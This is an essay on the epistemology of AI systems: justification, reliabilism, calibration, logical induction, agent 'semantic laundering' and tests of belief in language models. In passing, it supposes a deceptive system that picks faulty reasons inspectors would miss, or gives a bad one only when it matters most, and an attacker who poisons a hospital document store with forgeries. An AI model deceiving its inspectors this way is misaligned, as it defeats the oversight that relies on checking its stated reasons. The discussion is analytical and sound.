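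Philosophers call evidence like this, which turns an agent away from the truth, a misleading defeater. Baltag and colleagues discuss such defeaters. One remedy is to let the agent discount some of its evidence. Shi, Smets and Velázquez-Quesada (2021) use Dung's theory to select the evidence an agent bases its beliefs on. *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models (Extended Version)* (2025) extends the models to groups of agents. All this work assumes that someone has already established which situations each piece of evidence rules out. Establishing this is fairly easy for a directory entry but much harder for a long email.

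### Reasons that fall short of proof

Evidence models cannot represent a partial reason to believe a mathematical claim, because a true mathematical claim holds in every situation. Yet people often have such reasons, and someone investigating a neural network may need them too. How often the network will produce a dangerous answer on a fully specified range of inputs is a mathematical fact about its weights, but proofs about large networks are rarely feasible.

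In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed studying arguments that change an estimate without proving anything. They start from what they call the presumption of independence. If you know the averages of two quantities but nothing about how they are related, you should estimate the average of their product by multiplying the two averages.

The standard example concerns twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. About 1 in 13.8 of the numbers near a million are prime. If we treat n and n + 2 as independent, the chance that both are prime is about 1 in 191. But if n is a large prime, it is odd, so n + 2 is odd too, which doubles the estimate to 1 in 95. Since n is also not a multiple of 3, the chance that n + 2 is not a multiple of 3 falls from 2/3 to 1/2, which lowers the estimate to 1 in 127. Similar corrections for larger primes bring it to about 1 in 145. Estimates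 of this kind agree closely with actual counts, although nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes.

Each correction is a reason that anyone can check, and each is defeasible, since the next one may change the estimate again. The example also shows how someone could mislead an audience using only sound arguments. Someone who stopped after the point about odd numbers would leave the estimate at 1 in 95, which is much too high. Christiano and colleagues wanted a general procedure for turning a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments into a reasonable estimate. They listed properties the procedure should have, but no candidate they knew of had all of them. Their main open question was whether any procedure could use good arguments of this kind without also accepting spurious ones.

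### When a guess returns as an observation

A reason is useful to an inspector only if it is recorded accurately. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that common software for AI agents makes this record inaccurate. A language model alternates between reasoning and calling tools, such as a database search. The software adds each result to the text the model is working from and treats it as an observation. But some tools are language models too. In one of their examples, a medical "expert" tool guesses with a confidence of 0.65 that a patient has pneumonia and suggests amoxicillin. The system stores the guess as an observation and can then assert it without qualification.

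One account defines the warrant of a claim as the observations that support it, together with the rules of inference that lead from those observations to the claim. A step increases warrant only if it adds new observations or new, independently validated rules. Semantic laundering occurs when a claim with weak warrant passes through an interface, such as a tool call, and is then treated as having strong warrant without any such step.

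Their main theorem has three assumptions:

1. The software treats the outputs of the agent and of its tools as interchangeable claims.
2. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever the tool.
3. Claims generated by language models can influence which claims the software allows the agent to assert.

Suppose the agent makes a claim and sends it to a tool that contains another language model. Under the second assumption, the tool's reply counts as an observation, and under the third, it can affect the status of the original claim. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that circular justification is then inevitable, and that a better model would not remove it. They apply the same argument to systems in which one language model grades another. They propose labeling each tool as an observer of the world, a computation on existing observations, or a generator of new claims, and never counting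 a generator's output as an observation.

The paper says the theorem follows from its assumptions and needs no experimental support. It illustrates the assumptions with sample code and frameworks such as ReAct and LangChain, but does not measure how often deployed agents go wrong in this way. The theorem therefore does not show how much harm laundering does.

Pollock's theory shows why it is a mistake to record a model's conclusion as an observation. He holds that an agent can take only its perceptual input as given, and that everything else needs an argument, which a defeater can attack. If a system records that a patient has pneumonia as an inference from a model's output, evidence that the model is often wrong about these symptoms would undercut the inference, but if the system records the pneumonia as an observation, there is no inference to undercut.

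The charge of circularity is less convincing. Two doctors' opinions are also claims of the same type, but a second opinion can still be a good reason. Suppose two models each answer one kind of yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. If the models' errors are independent, the probability that they are both right when they agree is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94 per cent. If the second model always repeats the first one's errors, the probability stays at 80 per cent. The value of the second opinion depends on how far the two models' errors coincide, which cannot be determined from the type of claim.

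Romanchuk and Bondar could reply that the second model adds no new observation of the case. But a record of the model's past accuracy is an observation, and Pollock would allow an agent to infer from it, defeasibly, that the model is probably right this time. A model's output should then carry more weight than Romanchuk and Bondar allow, but less than an observation. They are right, however, that software that doesn't take a claim's source into account cannot make this distinction.

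Their comparison with Gettier is also loose. They call laundering an architectural form of the Gettier problem because a claim acquires the status of knowledge without any connection between its justification and what makes it true. But a Gettier case requires a justified belief. The software treats a laundered claim as justified, but by their definition the claim has weak warrant, so it fails the justification condition even when it is true.

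They also claim that labelling tools removes the conditions that Gettier cases need. The hospital assistant is a counterexample. Its directory is a database, which they class as an observer, and its answer follows logically from the contents of the directory and the room plan. No generator supplied any of the assistant's evidence, yet its answer is right only by luck. The labels would usefully prevent a certain kind of unsupported claim from passing as evidence, but they would not ensure that the evidence is true.

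### Where reasons end

The oldest objection to this view of justification is that it leads to a regress. If the assistant cites the directory, the nurse can ask why it trusts the directory. If it cites the hospital's rule that directories must be kept up to date, she can ask why it trusts that rule. The reasons either go on forever, return to something already in question, or stop at a claim for which the assistant has no reason. Justification logic can represent an endless series of reasons, in which e₁ is a reason for an axiom, e₂ is a reason to think that e₁ is such a reason, and so on. But the modeller assumes each of these reasons, so the series does not answer a sceptic.

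Pollock replies that reasons can stop at perception, because a perceptual state is not a claim and so does not need a reason. Similarly, a machine that works from documents can end its chain of reasons with the text it retrieved, which an inspector can check in the log. But the retrieved text establishes only that the page contains certain words. The machine still needs a defeasible reason to conclude that those words are true.

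When a language model answers from its training that Paris is the capital of France, it may have no source to cite. Someone who insists on stated reasons must either call that belief unjustified, however often the model is right about capitals, or accept the model's record of success as a reason. People can inspect that record, but the model itself may have no access to it.

The second objection concerns the effort of checking. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it, and a computer can check a fully formal one mechanically. In justification logic, !t stands for the result of checking t. If t is a reason for F, then !t is a reason to believe that t is a reason for F, as a referee's report on a proof might be. Applying Dung's cautious method also takes little computation, since it needs at most as many rounds as there are arguments. But no such procedure can establish that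 Dr Pires still heads cardiology. Somebody has to ring the department, and the nurse would not need the assistant if she had to do that for every answer.

Checking a random sample of reasons takes less work than checking all of them. If one reason in 100 is faulty, a sample of 300 will contain at least one faulty reason about 95 per cent of the time. But sampling works only if the inspectors can recognise a faulty reason. A deceptive system would choose reasons whose faults they were likely to miss, and it might give a bad reason only once, in the case that mattered most.

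The third objection, which is more serious for anyone investigating a machine, is that the reason a system gives may not be the cause of its belief. A black cat led Ingrid to believe that a neighbourhood was dangerous, but she could still cite the excellent evidence she had ignored. The usual models of justification logic do not capture this difference. In them, t : F holds if F is true in every situation the agent treats as possible and t is relevant evidence for F. Neither condition requires the agent to believe F because of t.

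For some purposes, it does not matter whether the stated reason is what produced the answer. A valid proof establishes its conclusion however the machine came to believe it, and the nurse who wants to find an office can rely on an up-to-date directory even if the assistant answered from memory. It does matter when someone needs to predict what the system will do next. If the assistant cites the directory but answers from its weights, correcting the directory will not correct its answers. Experiments described later measure how well language models' stated reasons match what causes their choices.

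An engineer can narrow the gap by building a system that derives its answers from a belief base. With an existing system, an investigator can remove the directory and ask the question again. If the answer changes, the original answer depended on the directory. If it stays the same, the assistant may never have used the directory, or it may have had another sufficient reason, as Henry did when he looked at the barn.

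## Justification as a property of the method

A language model that answers from its weights may have no reason to offer. On a rival view, it doesn't need one, because a belief is justified by how it came about. Alvin Goldman, who had earlier developed the causal theory of knowledge, set out this view in "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979). According to Conee and Feldman's *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, the central idea is that a belief is justified if and only if the process that produced it reliably leads to true beliefs. The believer does not have to be able to describe the process or know that it is reliable.

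Goldman wanted to explain justification without words such as "evidence" or "rational", which already presuppose it, so he looked at what causes beliefs. Ingrid's belief, for instance, was unjustified because a black cat caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains that people call beliefs unjustified when they come from wishful thinking, hunches and hasty generalisations, which often produce false beliefs, and justified when they come from perception, memory and careful reasoning, which mostly produce true ones. Goldman concluded that whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the process that produced it.

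A formal version needs a method M, a class C of situations in which an agent might use it, and a threshold t. A belief that M produces is justified if and only if

Pr(M's output is true | C) ≥ t.

The threshold t can be lower than 1 but should be well above 0.5, and reliabilists leave it as vague as the ordinary idea of justification. The probability can be the share of the method's outputs that are true in the actual world, or it can also include the outputs the method would produce in other possible situations. Since t is below 1, justified beliefs can be false, and the hospital assistant's Gettier answer counts as justified. This is the right result, because the theory so far defines only justification, not knowledge.

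Under Goldman's separate rule for inference, a conclusion is justified if the agent derived it from justified beliefs by conditionally reliable reasoning, meaning reasoning that mostly yields true conclusions from true premises. Whether a conclusion is justified therefore depends partly on how the agent acquired its premises. If two assistants stored the same entry for the head of cardiology, but one copied it from the personnel office and the other from somebody's guess, only the first would be justified in what it inferred from that entry.

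Goldman's rule and the formula can give different results. Suppose t is 0.9 and a conclusion validly follows from fourteen premises, each from an independent source that is right 95 per cent of the time. The conclusion is justified under Goldman's rule, but the chance that all the premises are true is below a half, so the conclusion may not be justified under the formula when it is applied to the whole chain. An engineer who wants to rely on the conclusion should measure the reliability of the whole chain.

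### Which cases to count

The formula also depends on the class C. Suppose a diagnostic model is right about 950 of 1,000 patients, and the threshold is 90 per cent. Fifty of the patients are infants, and the model is right about only 30 of them. Twenty of the infants had a blood test, and the model is right about 19 of those, including Ana.

| Class that includes Ana's diagnosis | Patients | Correct | Rate | Justified? |
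|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 950 | 95% | Yes |
| Infants | 50 | 30 | 60% | No |
| Infants who had the blood test | 20 | 19 | 95% | Yes |
| Ana alone | 1 | 1 | 100% | Yes |

Reliabilism faces what philosophers call the generality problem. Every belief comes from one particular process, which belongs to many types, and the types differ in reliability. In Conee and Feldman's example, Smith looks out on a sunny afternoon and believes there is a maple tree near his house. His method could be classed as perception, vision, or seeing a maple tree on a sunny afternoon. Olsson reports that Conee and Feldman called reliabilism "radically incomplete" without a rule for choosing among the types. Choosing the narrowest type doesn't help, because it makes every true belief justified and every false one unjustified.

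James Beebe proposed starting with everything the same algorithm does and dividing it until no further division makes a statistical difference. In the example, this means dividing the patients by age and then by blood test. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson objected that this rule either fails to pick out one class or keeps dividing until reliability is the same as truth. Jack Lyons would specify the algorithm together with the conditions that regularly affect how it works, as lighting affects vision. This suits eyesight, which psychologists can study one condition at a time. But in a neural network every part of the input affects the processing, so someone would still have to decide which parts count as conditions.

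Olsson looks to ordinary speech instead. People asked to name a labrador usually say "dog", not "animal" or "labrador", and he suggests that they describe methods at a similar middle level, such as "vision". Martin Jönsson found some support for this. He showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions, and they largely agreed on which verb described how each character had done so. Their estimates of the characters' reliability also correlated with their judgements of whether the beliefs were justified. This may explain how people talk about justification, but a doctor deciding whether to use the model on an infant without a blood test needs to know its accuracy for such infants, which in the example is 11 out of 30.

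Goldman has replied that the problem is not special to epistemology. Someone who watches Geraldine sink more than 80 per cent of her shots at basketball can tell that she has a reliable technique without being able to specify it. But the onlooker can't tell from this how well she would shoot from the other end of the court. It seems better to accept that a method is reliable only relative to a class, and to choose the class according to the decision at hand. The class should include a period of time, since a method's reliability can change. Weather forecasts have improved over the past twenty years, and a printed staff directory becomes less accurate with age.

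An agent cannot find out how reliable a method is by using only that method. In Jonathan Vogel's example, Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time it reads "full", she notes the reading, concludes from it that the tank is full, and counts the gauge as right. After many readings, she infers that the gauge is reliable. If it is, every step meets the reliabilist's standard, even though she has not tested the gauge. One diagnosis is that her investigation could never have produced evidence against it. Likewise, an assistant that checks its answers against the directory they came from cannot discover that the directory is wrong.

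### Calibration and the Brier score

Reliability as defined so far applies to outright answers. An agent that reports credences is calibrated if, for each credence p, a proportion p of the claims it gives that credence are true. For example, nine in ten of the claims it gives credence 0.9 should be true.

An agent can meet this standard and still be useless. Suppose four assistants answer the same 100 questions about whether a certain doctor is on duty, and the correct answer is "yes" for 50 of them. The first assistant has no information and always gives "yes" a credence of 0.5. The other three can sort the questions into two groups of 50, one where "yes" is correct 45 times and one where it is correct 5 times, but the three differ in the credences they assign to the groups.

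| Assistant | Credence in "yes" for each group | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 0.5 and 0.5 | Yes | 0.25 |
| Informed | 0.9 and 0.1 | Yes | 0.09 |
| Overconfident | 1 and 0 | No | 0.10 |
| Underconfident | 0.6 and 0.4 | No | 0.18 |

The Brier score in the last column is the average of (p − x)², where p is the credence and x is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. In the first group, the informed assistant scores 0.01 on each of the 45 questions where the answer is "yes" and 0.81 on each of the other five, for an average of 0.09. Its average in the second group is the same.

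If a proportion q of the claims in a group are true and the agent gives each of them credence p, its average penalty is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the penalty for poor calibration. The second is the uncertainty that remains within the group, which an agent can lower only by sorting the questions better. For the uninformed assistant, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.25, because it does not sort the questions. Both miscalibrated assistants have a better total score than 0.25.

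The formula also shows that the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an agent with credence q expects the lowest penalty when it reports p = q. The logarithmic penalty used to define usable information is also proper, but the plain distance between p and x is not. Under that rule, an agent with a credence of 0.8 expects a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 0.8 but only 0.20 for reporting 1, so the rule rewards exaggeration. A proper rule gives an agent a reason to be honest only if the agent wants a good score, and Flint's deceptive vacuum cleaner might have a different goal.

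The generality problem also arises for calibration. If the diagnostic model assigns a credence of 0.95 to every diagnosis, it is perfectly calibrated over the 1,000 patients, although it is right about only 60 per cent of the infants. Its Brier score is 0.0475. If it assigned 0.6 for infants and 0.968 for everyone else, it would still be calibrated overall and would score 0.041. The improvement is small because infants are rare, but an infant's parents would be told that the diagnosis is 60 per cent likely to be right, rather than 95 per cent.

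### Prices for sentences nobody has proved

A scoring rule can grade credences about mathematics once the answers are known, but an agent that has not had time to work them out cannot use it to set its credences. Coherence does not help such an agent either, because it requires certainty about every mathematical truth. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard, based on a stock market, for agents in this position.

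A slow deductive process publishes more theorems each day, like mathematicians adding machine-checked proofs to a database. The reasoner also sets a daily price between $0 and $1 for every sentence, which serves as its credence in that sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A trader is a rule for how many shares to buy or sell, given the prices so far. A trader is efficient if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

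We value a trader's holdings on a given day under every assignment of "true" or "false" to sentences that propositional logic allows, given the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if, across these valuations over time, its losses stay within a fixed limit but its gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

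Suppose the price of "8,633 is 89 times 97" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. The proof appears on day 10. Until then, the trader's loss is at most $4.50, even if the shares are valued at zero. From then on, every share is worth $1, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit. A logical inductor therefore cannot leave the price at 50 cents.

The criterion weakens the betting argument of Ramsey and de Finetti, which rules out any set of bets that is certain to lose money. By that standard, only a logically omniscient agent is safe, because a bookmaker who had done one multiplication that the agent had not could inflict a guaranteed loss. Garrabrant and colleagues consider only what an efficient trader could do, and they allow limited losses.

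They also prove that logical inductors exist, by describing an algorithm. It combines all the efficient traders into one, adding more of them each day, with budgets that keep the total possible loss finite. It then sets each day's prices so that the combined trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because the definition requires trades to vary continuously with prices, so a trader that would buy at a low price and sell at a high one must do neither at some price in between. Without this requirement, there might be no such price for the sentence "The price of this sentence is below 50 cents". A trader could buy it at any price below 50 cents, because it would then be true, and sell it at any other price, because it would then be false.

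The criterion implies that each price converges, because a trader could profit forever from one that kept swinging between, say, 40 and 60 cents. In the limit, the prices are coherent credences, with 1 for every theorem. Prices can also become accurate before proofs are available. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2 but take longer and longer to run as its input grows. Proving that it outputs one of these numbers for input n by running it may take far more than n days, yet the price of that claim on day n approaches $1 as n increases. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's formulas before he could prove them. If nobody can efficiently predict the distant digits of π, the price on day n of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of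 Logical Non-Omniscience*, add that logical inductors place strong trust in their own reasoning.

None of this gives a useful guarantee about the price on any particular day. We could replace the first million days of prices with nonsense and still have a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in a million days. There is also no program that can take any theorem and any level below $1 and calculate a day after which the theorem's price will stay above that level. If there were, we could decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while also watching for a price that was still too low after the predicted day. The price of a sentence that is not a theorem settles below $1, so one of the two searches would always succeed. But logicians have proved that no program can decide this for arithmetic.

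Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. It wastes computing power and cannot direct that power to the questions that matter for a decision. Suppose it assigned a credence of 0.97 to the claim that a certain network never produces a dangerous answer on a specified range of inputs. Being a logical inductor would not justify relying on that number today. The criterion shows that an exact standard can exist for reasoners who are not logically omniscient, but it applies only to an endless sequence of credences, so it cannot be used to judge a single belief.

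### How accurate evidence limits knowledge

Carter and Goldstein, in *Getting Accurate about Knowledge*, do consider single situations, and ask how the accuracy of an agent's evidence in each limits what it can know. They start from the idea that an increase in accuracy never reduces what an agent is in a position to know. One of their examples is a class register with some errors. If more of the pupils had been where it recorded them, a reader could still have learned everything about attendance that she can learn from it now. The comparison keeps the evidence fixed and varies only the world. One way to measure accuracy is to apply the Brier score to the probabilities that the evidence supports.

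In the simplest version of the principle, if the same evidence is at least as accurate in a second situation as in the first, the agent can know in the second everything it can know in the first. This is too strong, because a stopped clock that happens to show the right time is as accurate as a working one, but only the working clock gives knowledge of the time. A weaker version allows for such luck. For any original situation, there is some situation where the same evidence is at least as accurate and the agent can know everything it could know in the original, or in any situation where that evidence is no more accurate than in the original.

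Even this version has a surprising result for Makinson's author, who believes the 999 carefully researched claims in her book and also believes that at least one of them is false. A reliabilist can call all 1,000 beliefs justified, since each may come from a method that is nearly always right. Carter and Goldstein show that the weaker version rules this out under three assumptions:

1. Nobody is justified in believing something that she can know she is not in a position to know.
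2. An agent can know what evidence it has.
3. For any two situations with the same evidence, there is one where that evidence is at least as accurate as in both.

The first two assumptions imply that, for each of the 1,000 claims, there is a situation in which the author has the same evidence and can know that claim. The third implies that some situation is at least as accurate as all of these. The principle then implies that there is a situation in which she can know all 1,000 claims. But she can know only true claims, and the 1,000 claims cannot all be true.

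Carter and Goldstein do not insist on the principle, and they examine several ways to avoid the problem. Allowing some exceptions to the first assumption is not enough, because there is no particular claim that the author knows she fails to know. A reliabilist could adopt a still weaker version, which requires only that for each less accurate situation there is some more accurate one where the agent can know at least as much. This avoids the result about the author, because it does not require a single situation in which she can know everything at once.

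The weakest version still implies that an agent cannot know that its evidence is misleading. Suppose an agent knows that its evidence is less accurate than it would be in situation v. By the principle, there is a situation at least as accurate as v in which the agent can know the same thing. But the claim would be false in that situation, and nobody can know a falsehood. Makinson's author may be a counterexample, since she seems to know that her book contains a mistake, but that depends on how we measure accuracy. If the principle holds, a hospital assistant with an old directory cannot know from its current evidence that this evidence is misleading. A note that nobody has updated the directory since March would be new evidence, which somebody else would have to supply.

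### Chatbots and access to reasons

Reliabilism makes it fairly easy to credit machines with justification. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google, adopts a view of this kind. They say an AI system can give justified outputs without understanding what truth is, so long as it reliably tracks the truth, but they leave aside whether such systems have justified beliefs. For a system to deserve trust, they also want ways to test its claims and trace where they came from, so in practice they ask for more than a record of reliability.

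Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, which appeared online in December 2025, argues that chatbots increasingly meet reliabilist standards for knowledge but fail standards that require access to reasons. Hila relies on Ernest Sosa's distinction between "animal" knowledge, which needs only a reliable process, and reflective knowledge, which also requires understanding why one's belief is well founded. According to Hila, language models may have the first kind but lack the second, because they cannot examine the basis of what they have learned or weigh evidence for themselves. Instead, they pass on conclusions that people have already justified.

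People do this too. Most people who use Pythagoras's theorem have never worked through a proof of it. Hila thinks a society can tolerate this as long as some of its members have worked through one and others check whether their sources are reliable. The danger is that people who can get correct answers from a chatbot will stop working through proofs and checking sources.

Hila's argument rests mainly on how language models learn, and parts of it are too sweeping. For example, a model that finds a new proof, which a computer then checks, is not passing on a conclusion that someone had already justified. Hila also cites the false statements that models invent as a sign that they lack reflective knowledge, but these count just as much against the models' reliability, which is the standard they are supposed to meet. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model has any access to the basis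 of its answers.

Hila is right that a model's reliability depends on its sources. Sanford Goldberg argues that when one person believes another's testimony, the justification for that belief depends partly on how reliably the informant formed their own belief. If a model learned a claim from one carelessly written web page, the model's belief would be unjustified even if its own processing were faultless.

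### The clairvoyant and the demon's victim

Laurence BonJour's 1980 example of Norman is the best-known objection to the claim that reliability is sufficient for justification. Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance, but no evidence about whether he has it or whether such powers exist at all. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York, and he is right. His belief is justified by the reliabilist's standard, but BonJour thought it plainly was not, because from Norman's own point of view it is no better than a hunch.

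Goldman later suggested that people judge beliefs by consulting mental lists of good and bad methods, and that clairvoyance resembles methods on the bad list. This explains why people judge Norman's belief unjustified, but doesn't show that they are right. Lyons adds the condition that a belief not based on inference is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through learning and inborn constraints, as eyesight did. Norman's clairvoyance seems not to have developed this way. A trained network arguably meets the condition, since its design constrains what it learns. Lyons's theory might therefore count the beliefs of an accurate but unexplained network as justified while still ruling out Norman's.

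Goldman's other reply was that Norman's belief has a defeater. On his account, a belief is unjustified if the agent had another reliable process available that would have led it to give up the belief. This condition makes sense for the hospital assistant, which should not rely on the directory if it could easily have opened the email about Dr Wynne. But misleading defeaters are a problem here too, since a forged email could make a true belief unjustified even if the assistant never opened it.

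The dispute matters less to users of such an oracle as the oracle's record grows. After 1,000 correct predictions, an engineer has a good reason to believe the next one, even if the oracle has none. The two views of justification then agree about the engineer's belief and disagree only about the oracle's. If the engineer trusts the first prediction, before there is any record, the two views disagree about his belief too.

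In the second case, a demon gives people experiences exactly like ours, all of them false, and they reason from these as carefully as we do. Their perception is unreliable, so their beliefs are unjustified under simple reliabilism, yet many philosophers consider these people as reasonable as we are. A machine could be in the same position. Suppose an attacker replaces every document in the hospital's store with a consistent set of forgeries. The assistant compares dates, prefers the more recent page, and cites its sources, but its answers are all wrong.

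Some reliabilists answer that we should judge a method by how well it works in the actual world or in normal conditions, where perception is reliable. Hospital documents are also normally accurate, so this standard would make the assistant's beliefs justified. But deciding which conditions are normal raises much the same difficulty as deciding which situations are nearby. Others accept that the demon's victims lack justification and say they are merely blameless. Williamson's view that evidence is what one knows supports this, because the victims know less than we do and so have less evidence.

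Lyons points out that the victims' reasoning is still conditionally reliable, since it would mostly lead to truths if they started from truths. This is the more useful description for an engineer because it locates the fault in the hospital's document store. Replacing the forged pages will correct the answers without any change to the assistant. If the unexplained oracle began to fail, the engineer would see its success rate fall but would have no documents or stated reasons to check for the cause.

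## Tests of belief and knowledge in language models

An engineer can count an oracle's correct predictions without deciding whether the oracle believes them, but such a count is not enough to establish what a language model knows. Researchers have often relied on a single completed sentence, crediting a model with knowing that Berlin is the capital of Germany if it completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". But the same model may answer "Hamburg" when the wording changes. To find a better test, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) turned five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions on a language model in *Defining Knowledge*.

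On their account, a model believes P if it gives P high confidence compared with the alternatives. The comparison matters because a model may give fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence. They tested some of the definitions on a small model, Llama 3 8B, with "platypuses are mammals" as P.

| Definition, and the philosopher they take it from | Condition on the model | Llama 3 and the platypus |
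|---|---|---|
| True belief (Sartwell) | Believes P and everything that follows from P, and nothing that implies P is false | Fails |
| Justified true belief (Nozick) | Believes P and can supply a rationale or source for it | Passes |
| Knowledge as basic (Williamson) | Has P in its "knowledge bank" | No useful test |
| Intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | Believes P only because it aims at the truth | Not tried |
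| Successful prediction (Austin) | Probably believes P and its relevant consequences, and these are probably true | Passes |

The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have hair or fur. But it also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do, which implies that platypuses are not mammals, so it fails the first condition. When Fierro and colleagues asked for a step-by-step explanation, the model listed the features of mammals and explained that platypuses count as mammals despite lacking some of them, which they accepted as a justification. The model also passes Austin's condition, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true of nearly all mammals.

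The failure may not mean much. People also say that mammals don't lay eggs as a rule with exceptions, and the model's explanation allowed for exceptions. The first condition also requires believing everything that follows from P (logical omniscience), which no person could do either. The pass on justification is doubtful because the model wrote its explanation on request, and nothing shows that the steps in it led to the original answer.

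Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Of the philosophers, 54 per cent said that language models do not know anything at present and 11 per cent said that they do. Of the computer scientists, 31 per cent said that they do not and 34 per cent said that they do, a difference of about one person. More respondents in both groups, 24 per cent of philosophers and 55 per cent of computer scientists, said that models could know things in theory.

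The two groups also preferred different definitions. Among computer scientists, 52 per cent agreed that knowledge is true belief, while 49 per cent of philosophers disagreed. Majorities of both groups accepted the definition based on intellectual virtue. The definition based on Williamson did worst, and 84 per cent of philosophers rejected it. But it matches his view poorly, because he holds that only truths can be known, whereas a "knowledge bank" could contain falsehoods.

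Some of the disagreement about whether models know things probably arises because the question combines three others:

1. Does the model have beliefs? That is, does it take some things to be true, in a way that shapes what it does?
2. Does it understand the words "know" and "believe" when people use them?
3. Are its beliefs justified, by reasons it has or by the reliability of its methods?

A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, it might use the word "belief" flawlessly in stories about other people but have no stable opinions of its own. Conversely, a dog can believe that its dinner is in the bowl without having a word for belief.

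### Four conditions on a belief

Some sceptics argue that a language model has no real beliefs because it is trained to predict the next word, and so prediction is all it does. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses the goal of training with the means of reaching it. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, yet people also keep track of what is true, at least on some subjects. Similarly, a model might keep track of the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

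Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for beliefs inside the network, in some internal feature that marks sentences as true or false. They set four conditions. In rough terms, these are:

- Accuracy: the marks are mostly right on matters the model has had the chance to learn.
- Coherence: the marks fit together, so that a sentence and its opposite are not both marked true.
- Uniformity: the same feature does the marking for different subjects, such as geography and medicine.
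- Use: the marks affect what the model writes.

The better a feature meets these conditions, the more useful it is to call it a belief. The last condition excludes information that the network merely stores, like the videos in the memory of Flint's vacuum cleaner. The first condition makes the standard stricter in one respect than the ordinary notion of belief, since a person who is wrong about nearly everything still has beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept such departures from ordinary usage because they want a notion that investigators can apply and measure.

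They considered behaviour weak evidence about models. Bets, or payments for forecasts according to the Brier score, can reveal what a person believes, but a model cannot collect the money and may not care about it. However, they noted that researchers can restart a model with no memory of earlier questions. This makes a fairly strong behavioural test possible. Someone who has just put a patient's risk of kidney disease at 30 per cent will try to stay consistent when offered a bet on it. A model in a new conversation has no earlier answer to match, so if its answers agree across conversations, something else must explain the agreement.

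### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ran such a test on nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They started from the view, common among interpretationist philosophers, that a system has certain beliefs and desires if attributing them to it predicts its actions well enough. They asked whether a single number for each case, a degree of belief, could predict how a model would answer many different questions about that case.

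They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient's details from a US health survey, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads a transcript of Werewolf, a party game in which most players try to identify the werewolves hidden among them, and the unknown is whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, it reads the materials of a social science experiment, and the unknown is which of two conditions produced the higher average result. Each model answered sixteen prompts about every case.

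| Kind of prompt | Number | Example for kidney disease |
|---|---|---|
| Report of likelihood | 3 | Give a probability, choose a range, or choose a phrase such as "very likely" |
| Plain decision | 1 | Should this patient be screened? |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 20 per cent |
| Bet | 4 | Gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
| Decision with costs | 4 | A missed case is 4 times as costly as a needless test |

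The examples in the last three rows are the same problem in different words. If the probability of disease is p, the bet has a positive expected value when 4p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 20 per cent. The same calculation applies to the costs. The other versions have thresholds of 5, 10 and 33.3 per cent.

Without further restrictions, the idea of one hidden number would be empty, because a number can store sixteen answers in its digits. Smolin and Wilder therefore limited how the hidden number z could be related to the answers. The average probability that the model reports has to equal z, which fixes the scale. Given z, the sixteen answers have to be independent of one another, so z must account for everything they have in common. For each decision, the chance of a "yes" has to rise with z along a simple curve:

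logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(z), with β greater than 0,

where logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x / (1 − x). For example, if α is 2.77 and β is 2, the model recommends screening half the time when z is 0.2, about 75 per cent of the time when z is 0.3, and about 16 per cent of the time when z is 0.1. A larger β brings the model closer to a strict threshold.

Smolin and Wilder fitted these curves to some of the cases, separately for each model and domain, and tested them on cases they had held back. For each held-back case, they estimated z from the three reports alone and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then estimated z from the decisions alone and used it to predict the reports. They measured success partly by the concordance index, the share of pairs of cases that the prediction puts in the right order. The index is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

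The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and z accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower, and scores tended to rise with general capability. Giving each case two hidden numbers, or allowing more flexible curves, did not noticeably improve the predictions.

Predictions for the strongest models also remained accurate in new situations, when Smolin and Wilder fitted the curves on two kinds of decision, or two domains, and predicted the third. For the best models, the answer to the simple request for a probability achieved over 90 per cent of the predictive success of all the other answers combined. With weaker models, the stated probability was a poorer guide, and wording mattered more. For example, they often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision about costs. This effect had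 largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra.

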